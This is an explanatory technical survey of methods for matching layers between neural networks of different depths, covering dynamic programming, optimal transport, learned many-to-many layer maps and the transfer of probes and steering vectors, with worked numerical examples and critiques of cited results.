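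A joint alignment searches for the set of matches with the best total score among those its rules allow. A layer with a flat row then gets its position partly from neighbours with clearer rows. But the rules determine part of the answer in advance. Dynamic programming, as used here, allows only matches that keep the layers in order, so it returns an ordered alignment even for unrelated networks. The usual form of optimal transport allows any order but fixes how much of the target model each source layer covers.

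### A path through the similarity matrix

An order-preserving alignment is a path through the similarity matrix from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right, down or diagonally. Dynamic programming finds the best path by working out, for each cell in turn, the best score of any path that ends there. Bhattacharya, Kalsariya and Manwani (2026), in *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks*, use it to merge two trained graph networks (networks that update each node of a graph from its neighbours) into one without further training. Their matrix S holds the CKA between layer i of model A and layer j of model B, and index 0 stands for the input. They anchor both ends, so input matches input and last layer matches last layer. In between, the score of a cell is

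$$dp[i,j]=S_{ij}+\max\begin{cases}dp[i-1,j-1]\\ dp[i-1,j]-\gamma\,\delta(i,j)\\ dp[i,j-1]-\gamma\,\delta(i,j)\end{cases}\qquad \delta(i,j)=\left|\frac{i}{L_A}-\frac{j}{L_B}\right|$$

A diagonal move advances both networks by one layer and is a match. A move down or right is a gap, which advances only one network and incurs a penalty. The penalty is γ times the cell's distance from the line of equal relative depth, so a gap that lands on the line has no penalty. Once the table is full, the algorithm traces the best path back from the last cell and keeps the diagonal moves as matches.

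Suppose A has two layers and B has four. With the inputs included, the similarity matrix is 3 × 5:

| | B0 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

With γ = 2, the recurrence gives these scores:

| | B0 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −2.0 |
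| A1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| A2 | −1.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

In the cell for A1 and B2, the diagonal move arrives with 1.4, the move from above with 1.1 and the move from the left with 1.3. Neither gap move incurs a penalty because the cell lies on the proportional line. The diagonal move scores highest, and adding the cell's own similarity of 0.6 gives 2.0. Tracing back from the last cell gives the path A2–B4, A1–B3, A1–B2, A0–B1, A0–B0. Its diagonal moves match A1 with B2 and A2 with B4, as the relative-depth rule does.

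The similarities alone suggest a different alignment. A1 resembles B3 (0.9) much more than B2 (0.6), and B1 and B2 both resemble A's input. But a path that matches A1 with B3 has to make two gap moves along the top row, so its penalties total 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the winning path. The extra 0.5 outweighs the 0.1 it gains in similarity. The match for A1 is therefore a result of the penalty, but a reader who saw only the alignment would take it as support for matching layers by relative depth.

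### Why an unpenalised sum favours long paths

The recurrence needs the penalty because it adds a cell's similarity on every move, including gaps. Replacing any diagonal move with a move right and a move down visits one extra cell and adds its similarity. CKA is never negative, so without a penalty this replacement never lowers the score. In the example, the best path with γ = 0 goes right, right, down, right, right, down. It scores 5.5 and contains no diagonal move, so it matches nothing except the anchored ends.

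The penalty has to be large enough that the best path avoids such detours. In the example, A1 has no partner when γ is below 1.4 and is matched with B2 when γ is between 1.4 and 2.4. Above 2.4, the best path makes only gap moves that land on the proportional line, where the penalty is zero, and A1 is matched with B1. No value of γ matches A1 with B3.

The required γ also grows with depth. For two networks of L layers each, a detour off the diagonal lowers the path's score by γ/L and raises it by the similarity of one cell. If neighbouring layers score 0.9 and both models have 32 layers, diagonal moves score higher only when γ exceeds about 29. A value tuned on shallow networks would therefore return long paths with few matches on language models, without raising an error.

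Bhattacharya and colleagues tested only networks of two and three layers, where the anchors fix almost the whole alignment. Their results were worse when the depths differed. They measured the share of each parent's accuracy that the merged network keeps and reported the lower of the two. For one pair of architectures on a citation graph, this fell from 0.90 with two layers each to 0.37 with two and three. They attribute the drop mainly to the internal structure of one architecture, and we can't tell from the experiment whether a wrong layer match contributed.

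### Counting only the matches

Earlier work on weight transfer avoids the problem by summing over matches instead of over moves. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks*, give every layer of the shallower network exactly one partner in the deeper one, in strictly increasing order. With i for the shallower network and j for the deeper one, the lowest total cost is

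$$T(i,j)=\min\{\,T(i,j-1),\;T(i-1,j-1)+1-S_{ij}\,\}$$

The deeper network's layer j either has no partner and adds nothing to the total, or is matched with layer i of the shallower network. Every alignment has the same number of terms, so longer paths have no advantage and the method needs no γ. On the matrix above, it matches A1 with B3.

They also anchor the first and last hidden layers, which can change the alignment. In one experiment, they aligned two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, one with three hidden layers and one with five. With both anchors, the three layers matched layers 1, 2 and 5 of the deeper network. Without the last anchor, they matched layers 1, 2 and 3 in nearly every run, so the match to layer 5 came from the anchor rather than from the similarities.

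Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues then fused the two networks using each of the ten possible order-preserving alignments. When they balanced the depths by adding layers to the shallower network, the six alignments that paired the two first layers reached 90.7% to 92.5% accuracy, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. The other four reached 79% to 83%. The alignment they chose was the most accurate, by 0.01 points. On larger image networks, their chosen alignments beat random order-preserving ones by 1.7 points before further training and by 0.06 points after. Apart from the effect of pairing the first layers, fused accuracy differs little between good and mediocre alignments.

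Maximizing the sum of match scores can still assign many target layers to one source layer. Czyzewski, Nowak and Piechowiak (2022), in *Breaking the Architecture Barrier*, let one source layer supply weights to several target layers. If there are two source layers and three target layers, and every source-target pair scores a, then assigning all three targets to one source gives a total of 3a, and so does splitting them two and one. The paper divides each source layer's sum by the square root of its number of partners, which gives 1.73a when one source takes all three targets and 2.41a when they are split. However, it scores pairs by the shapes of the layers' weight tensors, so its alignment matches layers of similar size regardless of what they compute.

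*Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) cuts the deeper network into consecutive segments, one for each layer of the shallower network. Its segment-wise version scores only the last layer of each segment, while its layer-wise version scores every layer. On the example matrix, the segment-wise version matches B1 and B2 to A1, while the layer-wise version matches both to A0, which they resemble more. Xu and colleagues found that the layer-wise version often gave better merged models. It is also the better choice for finding a counterpart for every layer of the deeper network, since it scores them all.

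The position prior is still used in *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (Guijt, Thierens and colleagues, 2025), which connects medical-imaging networks to one another. Its algorithm for choosing the connection points takes each layer's approximate position into account. Those networks are nearly identical in design, so position is a reasonable guide. Between a 16-layer and an 80-layer language model, the same prior would impose the layer correspondence that the researcher wants to test.

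### Two levels of optimal transport

Optimal transport finds the least-effort way to move a quantity from one set of places to another. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) applies it twice, first between neurons and then between layers.

1. For each layer ℓ of model A and each layer m of model B, compute a cost for every pair of neurons, equal to one minus the correlation of their activations over the same inputs.
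2. Find the cheapest plan Q that moves mass between the neurons. With n neurons in the first layer and n′ in the second, every neuron in the first sends out 1/n and every neuron in the second receives 1/n′. The total cost of this plan is the cost of pairing the two layers, C.
3. Find the cheapest plan P between layers under the same kind of rule:

$$\min_{P\ge 0}\sum_{\ell,m}P_{\ell m}C_{\ell m}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_m P_{\ell m}=\frac1L,\;\;\sum_\ell P_{\ell m}=\frac1M$$

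L and M are the numbers of layers in the two models. Every source layer sends the same total mass and every target layer receives the same total mass, so every layer is used and none takes a disproportionate share of the matches. The plan does not have to preserve layer order. If the models have equal depth, at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one matching.

To score the result, Shah and Khosla use the two plans to rebuild each layer of A from the layers of B:

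$$\hat X_\ell=L\sum_m P_{\ell m}\,Y_m\,Q_{\ell m}^\top$$

Here Y_m holds the activations of B's layer m, and the factor L makes the layer weights sum to 1. The score is the correlation between each neuron's real and rebuilt activations on held-out inputs, averaged over neurons and layers. They ran the language models on 2,552 sentences, averaged the activations over tokens and held out a fifth of the sentences.

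They also ran three controls. The first shuffles the rows of P, so each source layer gets another layer's mixture, but keeps the fitted neuron plan for every pair. The second keeps only the target layer with the largest weight in each row of P. The third replaces P with the usual row-by-row choice, rebuilding each source layer from the single target layer with the lowest cost.

| Models | Full method | Shuffled layers | Heaviest layer in the plan | Lowest-cost layer |
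|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B and 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.505 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B and 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.467 | 0.477 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Llama-3.2 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.511 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Llama-3.2 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.498 | 0.524 |
| Llama-3.2 1B and Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.345 | 0.380 |
| Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.338 | 0.346 |

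The full method scores highest in every row, which Shah and Khosla credit to its global consistency and its use of several target layers at once. The controls suggest that using several layers matters more. With the layers shuffled, the method keeps between 91% and 98% of its score. Shuffling lowers the score of 0.558 for the two Llama models by only 0.048, and the score of 0.383 for Llama 3B and Qwen 3B by only 0.009.

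In four of the six pairs, the shuffled mixture beats the single lowest-cost layer. It probably does so well because averaging several predictions cancels some of their errors, and the shuffle doesn't remove the averaging. Shah and Khosla expected this control to do reasonably well, since each shuffled pair still has its best neuron plan.

The layer plan may still be right, but the reconstruction score is a weak test of it, because neighbouring layers are so alike that many plans rebuild activations about equally well. Anyone who reports a transport score as evidence for a layer match should report the shuffled score beside it.

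At the neuron level, the transport method matches individual neurons, but two separately trained transformers can store the same information along different axes of the residual stream. Linear prediction from one layer at a time, which can rotate and mix neurons, scores 0.737 for the two Llama models and beats the transport method in all six pairs. For image models, Shah and Khosla add a fitted rotation to the method, which raises the score in all ten pairs, in one case from 0.149 to 0.788. They found it too computationally demanding for their main language-model comparisons. The layer costs behind the table therefore come from a comparison that misses much of what the models share.

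### What equal mass decides in advance

Shah and Khosla's transport plans for language models run roughly along the diagonal, and single layers of a shallow model correspond to several consecutive layers of a deeper one. They take this as a sign that deeper networks spread out computations that shallower ones compress, but part of the pattern follows from the constraints on the plans.

Let A have two layers and B three. Counting in sixths, each layer of A sends out 3 units and each layer of B receives 2. Suppose the plan has to preserve order, so that no mass from A1 lands beyond mass from A2. If A2 sent anything to B1, A1 could send nothing to B2 or B3, and its 3 units would not fit into B1. So A1 fills B1 and has 1 unit left. If any of that unit went to B3, A2 could send nothing to B2 and would have to fit its own 3 units into B3, which holds 2. The unit therefore goes to B2, and only one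 plan remains:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

This is the relative-depth rule written as a table of weights. The same argument works for any two depths. If each network's layers divide the interval from 0 to 1 into equal shares, the only order-preserving plan gives each pair of layers a weight equal to the length of the overlap between their shares.

Now suppose that A1 really corresponds to B1 alone, with a cost of 0.1, compared with 0.8 for B2 and 0.9 for B3. A2 corresponds equally well to B2 and B3, with a cost of 0.1 each, compared with 0.9 for B1. The optimal plan is still the one in the table. It sends a third of A1's mass to B2, which A1 barely resembles, because B1 can receive no more. A plot of P would show a straight diagonal, although the true correspondence bends.

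The constraints also force the spreading. Each layer of the 16-layer Llama 1B sends out 1/16 of the mass, and each layer of the 28-layer Llama 3B can receive only 1/28, so every layer of the small model must spread its mass over at least two layers of the large one, whatever either model computes. The data determine which layers those are. The constraints would equally allow a reversed plan, with early layers paired to late ones, or a scrambled one.

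The order of the layers can therefore be a real finding. To measure it, Shah and Khosla compute one minus the average distance, in relative depth, between the plan's mass and the proportional line. A plan that spread its mass evenly over all pairs would score about 0.66. Their plans for the six language-model pairs score between 0.83 and 0.96, so early layers tend to be matched with early layers and late layers with late ones. Matching each layer separately by lowest cost scores between 0.59 and 0.67 in four of the pairs, which is no better than an even spread. It scores 0.80 and 0.93 in the other two.

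These scores also show how loose the order is. At 0.85, the score for Llama 1B and Qwen 3B, the mass lies on average 15% of the network's depth from the line, or about five of Qwen's 36 layers. A strictly ordered plan would have to stay close to the line, so a score this low also means that some matches cross. The measure can't test whether the spacing is proportional, because any balanced plan that comes close to preserving order will score close to 1.

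Giving every layer equal mass can also hurt the fit. In five of the ten pairs of image models, the transport plan without rotations scored below the best single layer, in one case 0.149 against 0.417. Fitting rotations reversed all five results, so poor neuron matching was part of the cause. But when one model has a long run of layers with no counterpart in the other, the plan must still assign their mass to some of the other model's layers.

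### Layer plans inside merged models

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, use the same two levels to copy weights from larger language models into models with 1 billion parameters. They keep the equal-mass rule but add an entropy term that smooths the layer plan, with a strength η of 0.1. Before the masses are balanced, two source layers whose costs differ by 0.05 get weights in the ratio

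$$e^{-0.05/0.1}\approx 0.61$$

so a slightly worse match still contributes more than half as much as the better one. Each target layer then receives a blend of weights from many source layers rather than a copy of its counterpart. They compute one such plan from the activations that enter each attention projection and another from those that leave it, and combine the two by taking the geometric mean of their entries.

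The merged models do better than the originals, for example by 6.5 points on humanities questions in Malay after further training. But Cui and colleagues don't report which layers the plan paired, and they don't compare it with a shuffled plan or with matching layers by relative depth alone. Most of the gain also appears when the source is no larger than the target. A source with 1 billion parameters raised the humanities score from 42.3% to 47.7%, and one with 8 billion raised it to 48.8%. The gain could come mostly from the further training or from the neuron plans, so it is weak evidence that the method found corresponding layers.

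## Learning which layers correspond from paired activations

A researcher can also use data to learn which layers correspond, without the ordering rule of dynamic programming or the equal-mass rule of optimal transport. The researcher runs both models on the same prompts and trains a small network to predict the activations at each of the target model's layers from those at all of the source model's layers. If the network gives each source layer an explicit weight in each prediction, those weights form a layer map. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues built such a network, MATCHA, in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*.

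### How MATCHA predicts one target layer

MATCHA has two parts. The layer map mixes the source layers, and the feature map translates the mixture into the target model's coordinates. With x_j as the source model's activation at layer j, the prediction for target layer ℓ takes five steps:

1. Look up the query q_ℓ, a learned vector of d numbers that belongs to target layer ℓ and is the same for every prompt.
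2. Multiply each source activation x_j by a learned matrix to get a key k_j, also d numbers long. Keys change with the prompt, because the activations do.
3. Score each source layer by the dot product of its key with the query, divide by √d, and turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.
4. Average the source activations with those weights.
5. Multiply the average by a projection matrix W, which gives z_ℓ, and add the output of a small two-layer network FF.

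$$\alpha_{\ell j}=\frac{e^{\,q_\ell\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_i e^{\,q_\ell\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}},\qquad z_\ell=\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}\,x_j\Big)W,\qquad \hat y_\ell=z_\ell+\mathrm{FF}(z_\ell)$$

Training adjusts all the parts together to minimise the squared error between the predictions and the target model's real activations. Before training, Sudakov and colleagues rescale each layer's activations by that layer's mean and standard deviation, so that layers with large activations don't dominate the error.

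Suppose the source model has four layers and d is 4. On one prompt, the query for some target layer has dot products of 0, 4, 2 and −2 with the four keys. Dividing by √d = 2 gives scores of 0, 2, 1 and −1, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.09, 0.64, 0.24 and 0.03. If the source activations are (1, 0), (1, 2), (0, 3) and (−2, 4), their weighted average is (0.67, 2.13). For a target model three neurons wide, a projection that turns (a, b) into (a, b, a − b) gives (0.67, 2.13, −1.46). The small network might then add (0.10, −0.20, 0), for a final prediction of (0.77, 1.93, −1.46). Another prompt produces different keys, and if the scores were 0, 1, 1 and −1, the same target layer would take 40% of its mixture from each of source layers 2 and 3.

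The design allows a one-to-one match as a limiting case. Sudakov and colleagues prove that if one source layer's score exceeds all the others by m, the row of weights differs from a one-to-one match by at most 2(L_s − 1)e^(−m), where L_s is the number of source layers. For a 28-layer source, m = 8.6 makes the difference less than 0.01. The keys contain no layer number, so the proof assumes that a linear function of an activation is enough to tell which layer it came from.

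All target layers share one feature map, which receives no layer number, so two target layers with the same weights over the source layers get the same prediction. This puts one-to-one rules at a disadvantage. When the source has 16 layers and the target has 32, the proportional rule assigns each source layer to two target layers, and the shared feature map has to predict the same activation for both. A blend of two source layers can give them different predictions, for instance with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for one target layer and 0.3 and 0.7 for the other.

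### Seven models and five ways to predict

The seven models are instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 16 to 36 layers. Sudakov and colleagues train a separate map for each ordered pair of models, 42 in all. They take prompts from LIMA, a small and varied set of instructions with 1,030 training conversations and 300 test prompts, and record the activation at the last token of each prompt. They group the pairs by number of layers rather than parameters, so a map from Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32, counts as going from bigger to smaller.

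Their main metrics test whether a predicted activation identifies its prompt. Recall at 1 is the fraction of test prompts whose prediction is nearer to the real target activation for the same prompt than to that of any other test prompt. Random guessing would succeed once in 300 times. Precision at 1 is the fraction whose real target activation is nearer to the prediction for the same prompt than to any other prediction. Jaccard at 5 compares a prompt's five nearest neighbours among the source activations with its five nearest among the predictions, and divides the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in either.

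The first of four baselines keeps MATCHA's feature map and replaces the learned weights with the relative-depth rule. The second takes the weights from CKA scores. The third follows *Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025), which matches layers by relative depth and fits a separate linear regression for each matched pair. The fourth is Shah and Khosla's transport method. The table gives recall at 1 and the AUC of a transferred probe. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

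| Method | Recall, deeper to shallower | Recall, shallower to deeper | AUC, deeper to shallower | AUC, shallower to deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Relative depth, shared feature map | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| CKA weights, shared feature map | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.593 | 0.597 |
| Relative depth, separate regressions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.639 | 0.652 |

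MATCHA also leads on the other retrieval metrics, though by less on some. When matching layers from shallower to deeper models, its Jaccard at 5 is 0.413, compared with 0.381 for relative depth.

The result in the CKA row may come from how Sudakov and colleagues turned scores into weights, rather than from CKA picking the wrong layers. They put the CKA scores, which lie between 0 and 1, through a softmax, and their search settings for this baseline don't include any further sharpening. Even if one source layer had a CKA of 1 and the other 27 had a CKA of 0, that layer would get a weight of only e/(e + 27), or 9%. The baseline therefore averages almost evenly over the whole source model.

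Such an average still reaches a recall of about 0.6. Recall compares prompts within a layer, so a prediction built from the wrong layers can score a hit if it carries enough information about the prompt. High recall therefore shows that the activation map works, but it is only weak evidence that the map uses the right layers.

### What the learned weights add

The relative-depth baseline and the separate regressions use the same layers, so the gap between them comes from the feature map. The gap between the relative-depth baseline and MATCHA comes from the layer map. From deeper to shallower models, the better feature map adds 0.14 to recall and the learned layer map adds 0.09. From shallower to deeper models, they add 0.06 and 0.12. Most of the gain in precision at 1 comes from the feature map, which adds about 0.40 in each direction, while the layer map adds 0.04 and 0.11.

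The separate regressions do poorly mainly because they have too little data. Each coordinate of a target activation needs one weight per source neuron, and the narrowest of the seven models has 1,536 neurons. With at most 1,030 prompts, a regression can fit the training data exactly and still predict badly on new prompts. From Llama-3.2-1B to Gemma-2-2B, its squared error on test prompts is 508, compared with 9.0 for the shared feature map with the same layers. The shared map learns from all layers, so it has many times more examples. The regressions do better between some closely related models. From Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B, they reach a recall of 0.90, compared with 0.78 for the shared map with relative depth.

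Part of the improvement credited to the layer map may come from tuning. For each pair, Sudakov and colleagues used validation data to choose MATCHA's settings from 72 combinations and the relative-depth baseline's from six. Some of the benefit of blending also comes from using one feature map for all layers, so a design with a separate, well-regularised map for each target layer might need less blending.

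The learned weights help most when the two models come from different families. Matching layers by relative depth already gives a recall of 0.96 from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.2-3B, but only 0.64 from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-3B. For the Qwen pair, a version of MATCHA with the layer weights frozen at their average reaches 0.84.

### The hallucination probe

To test whether the maps are useful, Sudakov and colleagues trained linear probes on the target model to detect wrong answers to trivia questions. They chose the target layer with the best probe and applied that probe to source activations mapped into the target model. From shallower to deeper models, MATCHA's AUC of 0.693 is clearly higher than the 0.664 for relative depth, since both vary by only 0.002 to 0.004 between training runs. From deeper to shallower models, MATCHA's lead of 0.004 is smaller than the variation between runs. The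 results don't include a probe trained directly on the source model, so it isn't clear how much performance is lost in the transfer. In a steering test on refusals, MATCHA did best on average.

Probe AUC tests the layer match even less strictly than recall does. The transport method almost never identifies the right prompt, yet its probe AUC of 0.652 nearly equals that of relative depth. A probe uses only one direction, so a map can preserve the ranking along that direction while getting most of the activation wrong. MATCHA without its small network has the best AUC in 11 pairs, and the full version has the best in 9, so the nonlinear part adds little to probe AUC.

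Sudakov and colleagues' per-pair results give a more useful clue about layers because they also include the target layer whose probe does best on validation data after the transfer. The table lists these layers for MATCHA, with the lowest and highest over the six source models.

| Target model | Layers | Best probe layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 8–10 | 0.50–0.63 |
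| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 12–16 | 0.43–0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14–18 | 0.44–0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 17–20 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 16–19 | 0.57–0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24–27 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 3–20 | 0.12–0.77 |

Except for Gemma, the best layer barely depends on the source model. It is near the middle of the Llama models and about two thirds of the way through the Qwen models. The proportional rule would match layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B, six layers before the earliest layer in that row. The six sources share the same target probes, so their agreement mostly reflects where those probes work well and doesn't confirm the learned layer maps. The agreement does suggest that this concept becomes readable at different relative depths in the two families, which fits the finding that matching by relative depth loses the most performance between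 families.

### Does the correspondence change with the prompt?

MATCHA's layer weights depend on the prompt because its keys do. To see whether this matters, Sudakov and colleagues tested two variants that use the same layer weights for every prompt. One replaces the keys with learned constants, and the other learns the table of weights directly. Both did worse than MATCHA on every metric. The learned table had an average recall of 0.71, compared with about 0.83 for MATCHA. Sudakov and colleagues conclude that the correspondence between two models may depend on the input.

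A third variant, which averages MATCHA's weights over a validation set and keeps that average fixed during testing, complicates this conclusion. This frozen map has the lowest squared error in 21 of the 42 pairs, while MATCHA itself has the lowest in 15. In 27 pairs the frozen map works in every training run, with a mean recall of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the learned table and 0.72 for relative depth. A fixed layer map is enough in those pairs, and the learned table probably does worse because it is hard to train, not because it ignores the prompt.

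The frozen map fails in the other 15 pairs, which include all six with Gemma as the target. In 13 of them, its recall has a standard deviation above 0.2 over the three training runs, so it works in some runs and fails in others. From Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the frozen map has a recall of 0.58 ± 0.38, while the full method has 0.78 ± 0.01. The full method's three runs reach about the same recall, but their layer maps rely on the prompt to very different degrees. The apparent effect of the prompt on the correspondence therefore depends partly on the training run, so researchers who want to interpret it should train several times and compare the maps.

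### Do the weights show correspondence?

The learned maps, averaged over validation prompts, follow a bent version of the relative-depth line, and each target layer puts weight on a band of neighbouring source layers. Sudakov and colleagues interpret the band as a sign that the correspondence is inherently many-to-many, but there are other reasons to expect a band.

MATCHA's weights are attention weights, and researchers have long argued about whether those explain anything. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that very different weights could give equivalent predictions in text models. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) shows that the output can't determine the weights if there are more weights than linearly independent vectors to mix. MATCHA has at most 36 weights per target layer and mixes vectors of at least 1,536 numbers, so the output probably does determine its weights.

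Training still determines the weights only loosely, because neighbouring layers hold nearly the same vector. Suppose a block changes the activation by 10% of its size. Moving 0.3 of the weight from the layer before the block to the layer after it changes the mixture by 3%. This is a squared change of about 0.001 in the rescaled units of the training loss, compared with MATCHA's validation errors of 0.03 to 0.19. The loss therefore only weakly favours one split over the other. Shah and Khosla's shuffled layer plans kept over 90% of their reconstruction score, which points to the same redundancy.

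The keys also favour bands. They are linear in the activations, so for two neighbouring source layers

$$\frac{\alpha_{\ell,j+1}}{\alpha_{\ell,j}}=e^{\,q_\ell\cdot(k_{j+1}-k_j)/\sqrt d}$$

and k_{j+1} − k_j depends only on how the activation changed between the two layers. If it changed little, the keys and the weights are similar, unless training has strongly amplified the difference. Two more choices affect how wide a band looks. Averaging over prompts widens it, since a map that uses layer 10 on half the prompts and layer 12 on the rest would show both. The softmax also has a temperature that spreads the weights, which Sudakov and colleagues chose separately for each pair, from 0.5 to 8. Band widths from different pairs are hard to compare for that reason.

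*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that looking at weights is not enough to see which ones matter and that one has to change them. Sudakov and colleagues did this in their top-k ablation, which kept only the k source layers with the most weight for each target layer and rescaled those weights to sum to 1. A single source layer did much worse than several, and the full map beat every truncated one. But the feature map was trained on blends and had never seen a single layer as input, which accounts for some of the drop in performance. The relative-depth baseline is a fairer comparison because its feature map trains on single layers from the start, and MATCHA beats it by about 0.1 in recall. Blending several layers does predict better, but it might do so by averaging out noise or by separating adjacent target layers, even if each target layer has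 one true counterpart.

Choosing the layer with the lowest prediction error can also give the wrong match. Wang and colleagues matched each donor layer to the recipient layer that a regression could predict with the least error. Nearly every donor layer was matched to the earliest available layers, because later layers are harder to predict from any source. These matches worked poorly in downstream tasks. MATCHA avoids this problem within each row, where the target layer is fixed.

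The columns are harder to interpret because they don't sum to 1, and a source layer can have little weight in every row. To transfer a finding from a source layer to the target model, it is safer to train a second map that predicts the source model's layers from the target model's, and read that layer's row. If the two maps disagree by several layers, the match is uncertain by at least that much.

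### What one token per prompt leaves out

All of these results use the last token of a chat prompt. Chat templates usually end every prompt with the same few tokens, such as a marker that opens the assistant's turn. In the first layers, the activation at such a token is almost identical for every prompt, because few blocks have added information from earlier tokens. The early rows of the layer map are therefore based on activations that vary very little between prompts.

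Sudakov and colleagues' rescaling also leaves each layer's average activation vector in the data, because it subtracts one number per layer instead of one per neuron. Reproducing that average can account for much of the fit, as with the linear maps of Csordás and colleagues. The feature map can't store a separate average for each layer, so the weights have to supply it. The layer map could therefore be smooth and ordered partly because the average vectors change smoothly through both models.

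Subtracting each neuron's average activation before training would test this. Recording activations at other tokens would test whether the correspondence holds where models do other kinds of work, such as recalling facts about a name mid-sentence or copying an earlier phrase. Until someone runs those tests, the maps are best suited to findings about a whole prompt at its last token, such as a probe that predicts whether the answer will be wrong. For a feature that is active on particular words, the paired activations should come from those words.

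## Carrying probes and steering vectors to a model of another size

An activation map fitted between two matched layers predicts whole activations. Researchers can carry a probe or steering vector through these maps in two ways, and the right one depends on how they use the vector in its own model. They add a steering vector to an activation to displace it, and they take a probe's dot product with an activation to get a score.

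### The two transfer laws

Let h_A and h_B be the activations of models A and B on the same input at the matched layers, and fit one affine map in each direction:

$$h_B\approx M h_A+b,\qquad h_A\approx N h_B+c$$

N comes from its own regression. It isn't the inverse of M, which doesn't exist when the layers differ in width.

Adding a steering vector δ to h_A changes the predicted activation of B by

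$$M(h_A+\delta)+b-(Mh_A+b)=M\delta$$

The offset b cancels, so the vector to add in B is Mδ. This is the steering law.

A probe w computes the score wᵀh_A. Model B only has h_B, so the reverse map has to supply h_A:

$$w^\top h_A\approx w^\top(Nh_B+c)=(N^\top w)^\top h_B+w^\top c$$

The vector to use in B is Nᵀw, the probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. This is the probe law. The constant wᵀc adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking of inputs or the AUC. If the probe has a fixed decision threshold, leaving out the constant puts the threshold off by wᵀc.

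Moving a probe from A to B therefore requires the map from B to A. Mapping B's activations into A and applying the original probe there gives the same scores as the moved probe. Sudakov and colleagues tested MATCHA's hallucination probes by mapping activations this way.

### An example where the wrong law fails

Suppose model A has two neurons. The first, a₁, encodes whether a text is positive, and the second, a₂, encodes how long it is. Model B has three neurons and stores the same information as (a₁ + a₂, a₂, a₁ + a₂). The maps are

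$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad N=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-1&\tfrac12\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and both offsets are zero. The sentiment probe in A is w = (1, 0). The probe law turns it into (½, −1, ½), and the steering law would turn it into (1, 0, 1). The table applies both to four texts.

| Text (a₁, a₂) | Activation in B | Score, probe law | Score, steering law |
|---|---|---|---|
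| Positive, long (1, 3) | (4, 3, 4) | 1 | 8 |
| Positive, short (1, −3) | (−2, −3, −2) | 1 | −4 |
| Negative, long (−1, 3) | (2, 3, 2) | −1 | 4 |
| Negative, short (−1, −3) | (−4, −3, −4) | −1 | −8 |

The probe law recovers a₁ exactly. The steering law gives 2a₁ + 2a₂, which mostly measures length because length varies more than sentiment. As a result, the short positive text scores lower than the long negative one.

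Using the probe law on a steering vector is also a mistake. Adding (1, 0) to A's activation makes A more positive. The steering law turns this vector into (1, 0, 1), which is exactly how B's activation changes when a₁ rises by 1. The probe law gives (½, −1, ½), which raises a₁ by 1.5 but lowers a₂ by 1, so it would also steer B towards shorter texts.

The two laws give vectors in the same direction only if the map between the models is a rotation with uniform scaling, which makes N proportional to Mᵀ. If the map also skews the space or stretches it unevenly, the two laws no longer agree.

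### Three models from three families

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved both probes and steering vectors between instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using a different transformation rule for each kind of vector. These models are close in size, so the study is more about moving between families than between sizes. Sadeghi and Becker matched layers by relative depth, which they fixed in advance at about 0.44. Counting from 0, this is layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma.

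The maps were fitted by ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia, using the activation at each text's last token. The fitting used no data for the two concepts under test, the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews. For each concept, the steering vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. The probe uses the same difference, corrected for directions in which activations vary a lot within a class.

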